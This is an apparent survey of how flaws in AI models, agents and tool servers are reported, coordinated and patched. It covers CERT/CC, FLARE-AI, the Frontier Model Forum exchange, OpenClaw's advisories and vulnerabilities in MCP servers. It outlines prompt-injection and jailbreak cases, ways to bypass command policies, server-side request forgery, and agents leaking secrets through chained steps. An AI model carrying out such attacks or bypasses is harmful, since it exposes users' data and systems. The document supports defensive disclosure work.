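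Researchers also have to worry about copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It has an exemption for good-faith security research, but it is doubtful that this protects someone who studies a model's bias or its willingness to give dangerous advice. HackerOne cites several recommendations to extend the exemption to AI safety research, including a call by the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee for the Copyright Office to do so. Vendors' own policies rarely help researchers understand the law. In the Piao survey, only 36% of the policies without AI terms had any clause on legal compliance, and three quarters of those named no particular law.

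A safe harbour also binds only the company that gives it. GitHub warns researchers in its version that it "cannot bind any third party", and HackerOne's AI text applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. This limits the protection for research on LLM applications, many of which run on another company's model. A researcher who tests such a product for prompt injection also sends the attack text to the model provider, whose terms the application vendor cannot waive. Under the HackerOne text, the vendor would have to support the researcher if the provider objected, but could not stop the provider from closing the account or bringing a claim.

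## Reporting one flaw to many affected companies

When an attack works on several companies' models, the person who finds the flaw has to report it to each company separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to inform a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

In a hypothetical case, a researcher finds a style of hidden text that makes models from two companies follow planted instructions. A third company sells a contract-review assistant that runs on both models, and the researcher shows that a planted document can make it reveal clauses from a customer's other contracts. The two model developers can train their models to resist the attack or filter it out. The assistant's maker can limit which contracts the model can read while it examines a new one. All three companies need the report because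 none can make the others' repairs.

It is hard to say how many flaws are shared in this way. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Gleave's organisation has found universal jailbreaks in models from all the frontier developers, the companies with the most capable models. This shows that they all have the same kind of problem, but not that one jailbreak works on all their models. But on several occasions researchers came to Longpre and colleagues with flaws that affected more than one developer, and asked where to report them.

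### How CERT/CC coordinates several vendors

Software vendors have long faced this problem because many products share components. CERT/CC, part of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, has dealt with it since 1988. A finder who doesn't want to contact every vendor can send CERT/CC one report, anonymously if they prefer. The form has up to 29 fields, 13 of them required. CERT/CC handles the resulting case on a platform called the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE).

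Staff then review the report and look for other affected products. For AI reports, the institute's AI Security Incident Response Team joins the review. The person who found the flaw can't easily find those products alone. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the institute, explains that someone who spots a problem in one model usually isn't checking whether other vendors, or the companies that build on their models, have the same weakness.

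If the report warrants it, CERT/CC arranges private disclosure to the affected companies, which prepare fixes under a common embargo. CERT/CC can then issue CVE identifiers and publish a vulnerability note, its form of advisory. Barton-Cooper and Gleave value this arrangement mainly because no single vendor owns the vulnerability or can suppress the finding indefinitely.

In the contract example, CERT/CC would contact all three companies and perhaps other model developers whose products the researcher never tried. CERT/CC and the companies would work towards one publication date, which could be hard to choose because limiting the assistant's access to other contracts might take days, while retraining a model might take months.

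In 2022 Allen Householder, also at the institute, published Vultron, a formal model of this kind of coordination. It lists the states a case can be in and the events that move it from one to another. Vultron separately tracks each participant's handling of the report, the embargo, and the vulnerability itself. A vendor, for example, may have received the report, judged it valid, accepted it for work or put it off. The embargo may be proposed, in force or over. The vulnerability's state depends on whether the vendor knows of it, whether a fix is ready and deployed, and whether the public or attackers know of it. Tracking these separately lets the model represent a case where one vendor has finished while another is still disputing the report. It also lets everyone see when the embargo no longer serves its purpose, for instance because somebody has published the flaw.

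The Vultron protocol fits the contract assistant's access bug better than it fits the two models. A fix for the bug is either ready or not, whereas the two developers may disagree about how low the attack's success rate must fall for the attack to count as fixed. Longpre and colleagues similarly note that a model has no clear line between an exploited and a non-exploited state. A shared embargo on a prompt injection therefore needs a shared standard for what counts as fixed, which the protocol doesn't give the coordinator.

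### Twelve reporting systems compared

While preparing FLARE-AI, a common reporting form, Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers had never heard of CERT/CC, although it was already available to them. They compared 12 existing reporting systems. Four are run for AI developers (one for Anthropic, one for Google and two for OpenAI), and the rest are run by coordinators, public bodies, incident databases and a bounty platform. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. They chose prominent systems, so the comparison is a poor guide to what smaller vendors do.

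They describe five problems:

- Reporting channels are hard to find. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to were unaware even of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.
- Systems differ in what they accept and how they classify it. Google, for example, defines four kinds of prompt attack and takes reports of only three in its reward programme.
- Forms collect different information. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd has 7 fields, and the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Most systems collect the model's name but not, in any standard form, the version or the way the reporter reached it, which developers need in order to reproduce a flaw.
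- Recipients seldom pass reports on, and those that do have no common machine-readable format for them.
- Finders get little guidance on evidence that is illegal to possess. Only one of the 12 systems, the AI Incident Database, gives instructions for reports involving child sexual abuse material.

Three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, nine have a route to public disclosure, and eight have some process for sharing reports or coordinating with other organisations. The last figure makes sharing and coordination look more common than they are, because it counts every system that has a process, even if the company hardly uses it. The eight include the Anthropic and Google forms and one of OpenAI's, yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

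Some of the differences between the forms come from conflicting needs. In the consultation, people who report flaws wanted a short form, and people who receive them wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem and route it to the right team. There is less excuse for leaving out whether a flaw is already public or soon will be, which recipients said they need to know to decide what to handle first. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms collect this information.

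### One report through FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is an open-source website that takes the reporter through eight steps and produces one report for many recipients. The researcher with the contract-assistant flaw first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers are no, yes and no, so FLARE-AI treats the case as a vulnerability. It would be an incident if harm had already occurred, or a hazard if nobody could exploit the flaw on purpose. If the flaw had involved child sexual abuse material, FLARE-AI would have stopped the submission and directed the researcher to the proper authorities.

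In the second step, the researcher identifies the affected systems and can add contact details. It would help to name both models and their versions, and to explain that the attack also works through another company's product. A researcher who doesn't know which model a product runs on can choose "unknown".

Later steps depend on the earlier answers. Because someone could exploit this flaw, the researcher is asked what an attacker would need and what the attacker would want to achieve. Other questions cover who could be harmed and how severely, with separate ratings for individuals and for society, because a flaw that hardly matters to one user can matter a great deal across millions. The researcher describes the attack, explains how to reproduce it and can attach evidence. For a prompt injection, the attack's success rate is especially useful, and the report format has an optional field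 for it. FLARE-AI also displays the selected vendors' policies that the flaw may violate. Finally, the researcher can record any plan to publish, the time frame and which organisations have already been told. Only six of the up to 30 fields are compulsory.

In the eighth step the researcher downloads the report and chooses who should get it. FLARE-AI preselects recipients based on the researcher's answers. In this case they would presumably be the two model developers, CERT/CC and one or more databases. In the design that Longpre and colleagues describe, developers receive the full technical details, while incident databases receive only what can be public. The report comes in a structured format that other organisations' software can read, and its fields match those that CERT/CC and the CVE catalogue use, so nobody has to retype it. A second version adds links that identify the model and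 its developer, so that databases can match reports about the same system.

The company that makes the contract assistant is the most likely to be left out. FLARE-AI can select the developer of any model the reporter names, but Longpre and colleagues leave to future work flaws that spread from a model to products that depend on it. The researcher would have to contact the company directly, or rely on CERT/CC to find it and any similar companies.

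FLARE-AI also records when the researcher intends to publish but doesn't negotiate a date with the recipients. Companies that receive the same report therefore have no common embargo unless one of the recipients acts as coordinator. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), an earlier paper from the same line of work, recommended a central organisation to sort flaws and coordinate among those affected. FLARE-AI provides the form and delivers the reports, but leaves coordination to bodies such as CERT/CC.

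### User tests and the state of the service

The evidence that FLARE-AI works is thin so far. In the consultation, security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. They ran into ambiguous terms, questions without an "unknown" option and file uploads with nowhere to explain the file. The developers fixed these problems, which made the form easier to use, but the sessions did not measure whether people report more flaws with it, whether recipients process the reports faster, or whether anyone repairs flaws sooner. Longpre and colleagues list these measurements as future work.

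Delivery was also limited at launch. The paper, written for a conference in the summer of 2026, describes a system that lets reporters choose from dozens of developers, agencies and databases, and several organisations had committed to connect to it. But Zhu and colleagues announced it on 1 July 2026 as a demo that delivers only to "a few organizations" that have agreed to receive reports. They don't name these organisations, but Carnegie Mellon University confirms that VINCE is one of the connected channels. A reporter can still download the file and send it to anyone else by hand. Neither the paper nor the announcement gives the number of reports received, and the project does not seem to have published it since.

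If many people use the system, duplicates may become a problem. Security researchers warned in the consultation that reports differing only slightly in prompt or output could flood it, and suggested software that recognises similar reports. The paper's summary of major design changes doesn't include this suggestion. One-click delivery would make the problem worse, since each duplicate would go to every selected recipient.

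CERT/CC's platform, VINCE, is already under pressure from reports of software vulnerabilities found with AI. In June 2026 the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which the administration launched in July as Gold Eagle. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs of these vulnerabilities and does not handle jailbreaks. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, it checks incoming reports, removes duplicates and opens a VINCE case for each one that qualifies. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said the rising volume of reports required tools beyond VINCE. AI flaw reports that reach CERT/CC through FLARE-AI will have to compete with these vulnerability reports for attention.

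### The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose

Barton-Cooper and Gleave regard FLARE-AI as a first step towards an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would have four functions.

- Intake would be open all year to users and outside researchers, after a check of each submitter's identity and with confidentiality terms narrower than the present ones.
- The clearinghouse would grade each jailbreak against a standard rubric written with input from all frontier developers. Outside specialists would check answers that seemed to meet it, for instance to judge whether instructions for making a pathogen were correct.
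- It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a fix. It would also help developers share defences, for example by hosting datasets for training classifiers.
- After the embargo, it would help the finder publish with credit and pay a bounty funded by participating companies. It would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks it received for each model, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

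The first three functions resemble what CERT/CC does, so AI may not need another organisation to handle the contract-assistant flaw. That flaw could be reported to CERT/CC today, because the attack leaks customers' data, which breaks a conventional security guarantee, and involves no dangerous knowledge. A universal jailbreak for weapons questions, however, may not qualify for a CVE identifier, and judging it takes a biologist or a chemist as well as a security analyst. The case for a new organisation therefore depends mostly on jailbreaks of this kind, for which secrecy and liability are also the hardest to settle.

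The clearinghouse's statistics would let outsiders compare how quickly developers fix jailbreaks. They cannot do so now, because each company knows only about the reports it has received and need not publish anything about them. Report counts would need careful interpretation, since a popular model attracts more testers and so more reports. Time to fix would be more informative, provided that the clearinghouse, not the developer, decided when a jailbreak counted as fixed.

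### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The largest developers already have a private information exchange. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from frontier AI (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). While members were preparing the agreement, the Forum briefed them on findings that some of them had already published, including several jailbreaks from Anthropic.

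The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an information-sharing arrangement among Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies share three kinds of information: vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, including jailbreaks; threats, such as signs that someone is trying to gain access to a model; and capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A recipient may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as training a model to close a known gap, improving filters or testing its own systems for the same weakness.

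If the two model developers in the contract example were members, one could tell the other about the attack, but no publicly described rule requires it to. The agreement is meant for risks to national security and public safety, and a leak of contract clauses may not be serious enough to qualify. The researcher is not part of the exchange, so they cannot submit the flaw there or learn whether one company warned the other. The assistant's maker would not hear about the flaw through this channel unless it were also a member.

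How much the members share is unclear. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, judged that it was unclear how the agreement was being implemented and used. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and the brief in May added that this had led to concrete improvements at member companies. Neither document gives a number or an example that an outsider could check. Some details have to stay secret, but a count of shared jailbreaks, or of those that led a second company to change its defences, would reveal very little to an attacker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for figures on how much members use the agreement.

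The four arrangements differ most in who can start a case and who learns of it:

| | CERT/CC | FLARE-AI | Forum agreement | Proposed clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Researchers and vendors | Anyone | Member companies | Users and researchers, after an identity check |
| Who learns of the flaw | Affected vendors and companies that build on their products | Recipients the reporter chooses | Other members | All affected developers and relevant governments |
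| Common embargo | Yes, through the coordinator | No, unless a recipient arranges it | None described | Yes |
| Public result | Vulnerability note | None of its own | Occasional general updates | Researcher's account and statistics |
| Status | Operating since 1988 | Demo in July 2026 | In force since March 2025 | Proposal |

### Dangerous material in one place

Anyone grading a jailbreak for biological weapons has to examine both the prompt and the model's answers. The clearinghouse would therefore hold working attacks on several companies' models, along with some of the most harmful text those models have produced. A thief could steal all of this in one break-in instead of having to break into each developer separately. CERT/CC has taken a similar risk for decades by holding reports of unpatched software vulnerabilities, but a patched vulnerability becomes much less useful to attackers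 as users upgrade. Blocked jailbreaks can stay useful to attackers, so the clearinghouse's archive would probably remain dangerous for longer.

Longpre and colleagues recognise that a central collection of flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI is supposed to keep no reports on its own servers. But their paper also describes a way for recipients to retrieve reports and export them in bulk, which seems to require a stored copy somewhere. If the developers build this feature, they will have to explain who holds the copies.

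For illegal images, child-safety organisations advised Longpre and colleagues to separate the evidence, which would go only to an authority entitled to handle it, from a cleaned-up report identifying the model and the kind of failure. As a partial solution, a clearinghouse could divide weapons-related reports in a similar way. A few cleared specialists would see the answers and destroy them after grading, the affected developers would get the prompts, and everybody else would get only the grade. This would keep weapons instructions out of the archive, though it wouldn't protect the prompts.

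The Forum's exchange involves fewer parties, which helps with secrecy, but it still gives up to six companies access to collections of jailbreaks. The Forum says the exchange is secure but does not explain how. Similarly, when the White House launched Gold Eagle, it had not specified how the clearinghouse would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

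### Liability and the role of governments

Fear of lawsuits may lead companies to ignore jailbreak reports, and a dated notice from a clearinghouse would be harder to deny in court. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave also count liability among the pressures that could bring companies into a system like FLARE-AI. Both effects are plausible, because liability gives companies a reason to avoid learning about a flaw if they can, and to show that they responded if they will be notified anyway. The clearinghouse would benefit from liability only if companies could not opt out of its notices, and the proposal's phrase "participating labs" suggests that they could.

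The proposal and the Forum differ mainly over sharing information with governments. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the relevant public bodies to hear of a jailbreak at the same time as the developers. The Forum warns that companies will rationally share less if sharing exposes them to regulatory reporting duties, and it limits its own exchange to members while it explores sharing with governments. The export controls that followed the jailbreak report on Claude Fable 5 give companies some reason for caution.

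The Forum's argument also suits its members, who would rather not have a regulator watching them. A government that learns of a serious jailbreak early can protect its own systems and check whether the developer acts. The proposed clearinghouse would grade a jailbreak before notifying anyone, so officials would receive an independent assessment with the notification, an advantage the proposal could emphasize more.

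The legal questions also remain unsettled for Gold Eagle, although participation is voluntary. Mondaq's legal briefing *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists liability and confidentiality among the matters companies should consider before joining.

### Competition law and money

Competition law limits what rival companies may agree on and tell each other. Jailbreaks are fairly safe to share, but information about capabilities of concern is riskier because it can reveal what a competitor's next model will be able to do. The Forum says it built its legal and technical arrangements to comply with antitrust law and protect intellectual property, and the list of permitted uses presumably serves the same purpose. It has not publicly explained how it checks that recipients keep to the list.

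A clearinghouse would reduce direct contact among rivals, which should help. But if companies funded bounties jointly, they would be financing a common price for jailbreaks, and researchers might object that they had lost the chance of a better offer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't discuss competition law. An obvious precaution would be for the clearinghouse to set the rewards without consulting the companies that pay them.

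The proposal assigns the bounties to participating companies but also doesn't specify who would pay for the staff, secure storage and outside experts. If the same companies paid for everything, they would be funding the grading of their own products. That is better than grading themselves, since no single company could dictate a result, but a large contributor could threaten to leave. Warning companies that paid nothing would give others less reason to pay, but not warning them would leave their users exposed to an attack the clearinghouse knew about. CERT/CC's practice of informing affected vendors seems the better model, and it probably requires some public or charitable money.

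Money will not help a clearinghouse that promises too much. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts called the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown, though they conceded that it could help organisations decide what to patch first. A jailbreak clearinghouse could start with notification and a common embargo, which would solve the finder's main problem, and add grading and rewards later.

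### Who may join

Identity checks would keep some malicious people out of the clearinghouse, but they would also exclude people with good reasons to report anonymously, such as employees of an affected company or finders who fear legal action. FLARE-AI makes contact details optional, even though this makes follow-up questions harder. The clearinghouse could also take anonymous reports, because receiving a jailbreak from a stranger carries little risk compared with giving one out. It could then check the identities only of people who want a bounty or access to other researchers' findings.

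On the receiving side, the Forum's six participants do not include SpaceXAI, among others, or the many firms that build products on members' models. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Each new participant means one more company is informed, but also adds a place from which a jailbreak could get out, so the Forum may well stop expanding before it reaches small companies. Longpre and colleagues worry that smaller developers will also find it harder to connect to FLARE-AI, since larger organisations have more resources for handling machine-readable reports. The contract assistant's maker could therefore still be the last to learn of the flaw, even though it might be able to stop the leak sooner than anyone else.

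## Patching open-source agents and tool servers

Once maintainers receive a report of a flaw, they have to fix the program and get the fix to everyone who runs it. With open-source software, outsiders can follow most of this process because the code, its history and the security advisories are public. The flaws documented there are mostly ordinary bugs in the harness or its attached tools, which a programmer can fix permanently. Even so, some fixes have closed one route for an attacker and left a similar one open.

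### From private report to upgrade

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in an agent whose code is published on GitHub. The researcher reports it privately to the maintainers, the people who decide what goes into the code. The maintainers reproduce the problem, write a fix and save it as a commit, a recorded change that shows which lines they added or removed. They then publish an advisory and a numbered release containing the fix. Everyone who runs the agent has to upgrade, and so does everyone who has built another product on it.

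An attacker can often identify a flaw by reading the public commit that fixes it, so maintainers have good reason to publish the release and the advisory soon after the commit. People who have modified the code can't simply install the new release. They need to find the commit and copy the change into their own version.

Public records of vulnerability disclosures can contain errors. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (2025) collected 5,171 advisories reviewed by GitHub's staff, covering 1,987 projects, and found that their publication dates could be inconsistent. The data also indicated that 32.9% of the advisories with a CVE identifier were missing from the US National Vulnerability Database, when the true figure was 0.8%. Anyone using such data to measure how quickly a project fixes its flaws should check the dates first.

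### OpenClaw's advisories

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people install on their own computers. Users can send it requests through messaging apps such as Telegram or Slack, and it can run commands, change files and operate a web browser. Its developers released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot and renamed it twice, settling on OpenClaw on 29 January 2026. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reports that it gained more than 200,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) within weeks, while the project had no mature process for handling security reports.

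They studied the 470 advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 by 16 February. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of February, while the maintainers were still merging fixes from the audit, and 247 more came between March and mid-April. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 602 by 15 May. The rate was about twelve advisories a day in late February and about five a day from March to mid-May.

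*Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) later counted 629 GitHub advisories for OpenClaw, the most of any project in its data. TensorFlow, a much older machine-learning library, came second with 421, and most projects had only one. These counts don't show that OpenClaw is the least secure project on GitHub, because a popular agent with access to people's files attracts many researchers, and a project that fixed its flaws without disclosing them would have fewer advisories.

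Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the advisories by the part of the program in which the flaw occurs, and compared the full set with an earlier snapshot:

| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | Advisories in February | Advisories by 15 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connects the other parts and checks who may use them | 40 | 121 |
| Messaging channels | Receive messages from 15 platforms | 35 | 119 |
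| Command policy | Decides which system commands may run | 46 | 77 |
| Tool dispatch | Turns the model's decisions into actions | 40 | 69 |
| Container | Confines the agent's tools to a sealed-off environment | 17 | 39 |
| Plug-ins and skills | Load add-ons, including those by third parties | 7 | 28 |
| Model context | Holds the text that the model reads | 5 | 11 |
| Other parts | Host system, model provider, links between agents | 0 | 6 |
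| Total | | 190 | 470 |

The gateway also has the most serious flaws, with seven advisories rated critical and 47 rated high. Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the text that the model reads, where prompt injection happens. Prompt injection matters more to OpenClaw than that count suggests, because advisories record what maintainers can repair in a release, and an attacker may well use injected text to reach a flaw in another row of the table.

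Some people report security problems in public. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) examined 358 security-labelled entries in OpenClaw's public issue tracker, where anyone can describe a problem. They judged that 180 raised a concrete security concern, of which 137 were closed and 43 were still open. A closed issue isn't necessarily fixed, since maintainers also close duplicates and reports they disagree with. Akhond and colleagues also didn't test whether an attacker could exploit each problem. But any real vulnerability in this tracker has no embargo, because attackers can read about it as soon as the maintainers can.

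### Why the flaws cluster

OpenClaw's command policy analyses the text of each command before it runs, to identify the command and check it against a list of permitted ones. But the same operation can be written in many ways. Someone can split a command across lines, start one program through another, or abbreviate the name of an option. The policy may then approve a command that looks harmless but does something else when the operating system runs it. Maintainers can update the policy to recognise each new spelling, but researchers keep finding others. Suwansathit and colleagues trace a large group of the 77 command-policy advisories to the assumption that a command's text is enough to identify it.

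OpenClaw has separate code for each of the 15 messaging platforms, and each has its own check that the sender is someone the user has authorised. Correcting the check for one platform therefore doesn't correct the others. The recurring mistake was to identify senders by a detail that can change on the platform, such as an editable name.

Attackers can also combine flaws in different parts. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three advisories, each rated moderate or high, whose flaws together let an attacker without a login run code on the user's machine. Ranking the three by their separate ratings would understate their urgency. Repairing one might break this chain, but attackers could still use the other two in another. Some attacks avoid the repaired part altogether. One malicious add-on worked entirely through instructions to the model and never touched the command policy, so no improvement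 to that policy would have stopped it.

Small mistakes in a local agent have large effects because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, every part of it runs with all the privileges of the user who started it. Nothing inside the agent stops a fault in one part from affecting the others. Parts that are safe individually can also be unsafe together, for example if the agent runs an add-on's setup code before it checks the add-on's permissions.

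Zhang and colleagues also tested whether rules based on old flaws could catch new ones. They used 229 earlier OpenClaw advisories to write rules for Semgrep and CodeQL, two programs that scan source code for security bugs, then tried the rules on 217 later advisories. Semgrep found 21.7% of the later flaws with its standard commercial rules and 66.8% with the new ones. For CodeQL, the figure rose from 13.8% to 75.1%. The new rules probably caught so many later flaws because the same mistakes kept recurring. But some of the gain may come from rules that simply flag more code, since a preliminary run on OpenClaw's live code produced so many alarms that people had to sort through them by hand.

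### Advisories without a fix commit

Zhang and colleagues used OSV.dev, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, to look for the commit that fixed each flaw. They couldn't find one for 130 of the 602 advisories (22%). The maintainers may still have fixed all of these flaws, because an advisory can name a fixed version without linking to the commit that fixed it.

The missing commit link matters little to users who just want to upgrade, but a good deal to anyone who wants to check the patch. Without it, they have to compare two whole releases of a program that was receiving dozens of security fixes at about the same time, and guess which changes fix which flaw. They can retry the original attack if the advisory describes it in enough detail, but a failed attack shows only that one input no longer works. They need to read the change to find out whether it covers other inputs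 and whether the same mistake survives in nearby code. People who maintain a modified copy of OpenClaw are worse off, because they don't know which changes to copy.

OpenClaw's record is good by older standards. In a dataset of open-source vulnerabilities, *Automated Mapping of Vulnerability Advisories onto their Fix Commits* (2021) found a fix for 12% by searching commit messages for the CVE identifier, for 11% by following the links in the National Vulnerability Database, and for 22% by using both methods. The comparable figure for OpenClaw is 78%, although the methods differ. Raising that figure should be easy for new advisories, since the maintainer who publishes one usually knows which commit fixed the flaw.

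### Vulnerabilities in tool servers

Many agents get their tools from tool servers, programs that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic proposed in 2024. A server might let an agent query a database or convert documents. Companies publish some of these servers, and volunteers have contributed thousands more.

For *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched the National Vulnerability Database and the repositories of 100 popular servers to see how maintainers deal with vulnerabilities. They found 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. Of the 53, 43 (81%) were taint-style, meaning that untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation without an adequate check. In 27 cases, an attacker could insert their own commands into one that the server runs. In nine, the attacker could reach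 files outside the folder the server was supposed to use. The attacker doesn't need direct access to the server, because text that causes the model to call a tool with a harmful value can be enough.

Maintainers repaired 41 of the 53 vulnerabilities. They rewrote the operation more securely in 19 cases, cleaned or filtered the input in 17, removed the feature in three, and moved it to an isolated environment in two. The average repair changed 203.6 lines in 5.5 functions and 3.3 files. Shi and colleagues infer that these repairs usually aren't local one-line patches. That may be right, but the averages can't show it, because a few large rewrites among many short repairs could produce the same figures. Shi and colleagues also found that four of the 41 repaired vulnerabilities were still exploitable.

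The repairs took an average of 37.3 days from the first public report to the commit. For most of that time, attackers could read about the unfixed flaw. The average excludes the 12 vulnerabilities that were still open when the study ended, which had been public for an average of 92.3 days. Maintainers had replied to nine of these reports without fixing anything and hadn't replied to the other three. Including the open cases raises the overall average to about 50 days, and it would keep rising until they were fixed.

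He, Patel and Wang (2026) used a very similar search to build a second dataset for *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*. It contains 24 vulnerabilities, only 11 of them in tool servers. Shi and colleagues had kept 35 server vulnerabilities from their database search alone, so the counts clearly depend on how researchers decide what to include. The two studies agree that the main cause is insufficient checks on input, to which He, Patel and Wang attribute 18 of their 24 cases (75%).

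Large companies make these mistakes too. Three of the critical vulnerabilities were in Anthropic's server for Git, the program that most developers use to track changes to code. In version 2025.12.17, Anthropic fixed the two that He and colleagues discuss in detail. That version cleans the values it passes to Git and checks that a requested path lies inside the permitted repository.

Another five of the 24 vulnerabilities were in software development kits, the shared code from which programmers build servers and clients. A fix to a kit takes more steps to reach users. After the kit's maintainers release a new version, the maintainers of each server that uses it have to adopt that version and publish their own release before users can upgrade. If a server's maintainer has lost interest, its users may stay exposed even though the kit has a good patch.

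### A scan of 39,884 repositories

Researchers can now scan almost every public tool server for such flaws. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that works in two stages. It first analyses a server's source code to find places where a value supplied to a tool could reach a sensitive operation without an adequate check. It then starts the server in a test environment, connects an agent to it and generates requests that might exploit the flaw. Monitoring code shows how far each attempt gets, and the scanner revises the request accordingly. Sun and colleagues counted a vulnerability only when the attack had an observable effect.

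Their scan of 39,884 repositories found 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities. This count is a minimum, because the scanner covers only three kinds of flaw and two families of programming language, and it can't supply the outside services that some servers depend on. On a smaller test set, it raised no false alarms about 130 servers that experts had judged sound, and it found the flaws in 120 of 130 vulnerable ones. The second result overstates the scanner's detection rate, since the scanner had itself discovered 67 of the vulnerable servers.

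Sun and colleagues reported all 106 vulnerabilities to the developers, and 67 CVE identifiers had been assigned when they wrote. An identifier shows only that someone has catalogued a vulnerability, not that the maintainer replied, agreed or released a fix. The published list names the affected projects but has placeholders instead of CVE numbers, so people who run one of these servers must look elsewhere for the advisory and any fixed version. The results of Shi and colleagues are a better guide to what maintainers do with reports, and in that sample 23% of the vulnerabilities remained unfixed.

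These reports can also be hard to reproduce through an agent. In Sun and colleagues' two detailed examples, the model kept altering the harmful value before passing it to the tool, by restoring a normal-looking value or neutralising special characters. The scanner needed five rounds of revision in one case and eight in the other. A maintainer who tried an early version of the request might well have concluded that nothing was wrong. But unlike a pure prompt injection, this kind of flaw can be confirmed without a model, by calling the tool directly with the harmful value. An attacker who can reach the server can do the same, so a model's tendency to clean up suspicious values is poor protection.

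### An incomplete patch in Markdownify

Markdownify is a tool server that converts web pages and other documents to Markdown, a simple text format. One of its tools takes a web address, fetches the page and returns the text. The tool originally checked little beyond whether the address was empty. An attacker could therefore get the agent to request a page that only the server's own machine could reach, and the server would fetch it. Security researchers call this kind of attack server-side request forgery, and the flaw's identifier is CVE-2025-5276.

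A contributor added two checks so that the tool would accept only ordinary web addresses and refuse those that belonged to a private network. Shi and colleagues report that a user then pointed out that the checks were minimal and could be bypassed in all the same ways as the outside project's code they came from. For this reason, Shi and colleagues call the change a "mitigation" rather than a "fix".

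Checks like these are difficult to get right because they look only at how an address is written, and a name that looks public may still lead to a private machine when the server connects. OpenClaw's command policy fails in much the same way, because it relies on the text of a command to predict what the computer will do. It would be safer to check the actual destination when the server connects, or to run the server where it can't reach internal machines. The new checks are also in the code for only one tool, so any other tool in the same server that fetches addresses needs its own checks.

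Someone who read only the CVE entry could have installed the patched version and assumed nothing more was needed. The warning was in a comment on the commit, so readers had to find the commit to see it. For OpenClaw's 130 advisories without a recoverable commit, readers could easily miss a similar warning.

Shi and colleagues cite the Markdownify case as a reason to protect tool servers without changing their code. Their system, SpellSmith, adds security warnings to the tool descriptions that the model reads and asks the model to reconsider each call before making it. In tests with GPT-4o on 792 attack prompts, the share of successful attempts fell from 56.61% to 0.04%. Most of the reduction came from the request to reconsider, which lowered the rate to 2.19% on its own. Without that request, even a warning about the wrong vulnerability lowered the rate to 9.89%, compared with 6.69% for the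 right warning. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from making the model generally more careful, which could also lead it to refuse legitimate calls.

SpellSmith could be useful for a server that nobody maintains any more, but it is a weak substitute for a patch, because anyone who can call the server without going through the model can still reach the vulnerable code. The low success rates were also measured with known styles of jailbreak, and Ye and colleagues' tests of OpenAI's models showed that such rates may reveal little about a new style.

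### Novee's reports on three coding agents

Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, gives the clearest account of repeated patching. He attacked the coding agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the vendors' own code repositories. He first published the findings in late July and presented the full attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August, according to *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026).

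When an outsider proposes a change to a project or reports a bug, these agents automatically read the text and may run commands to investigate, without a person approving each step. They often have access to secrets, such as the passwords that let automated jobs publish new versions of the software. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes the general pattern. The harness approves a command because it only reads information, then publishes the output because it normally does so. Each decision looks reasonable on its own, but together they can put a secret on a public page.

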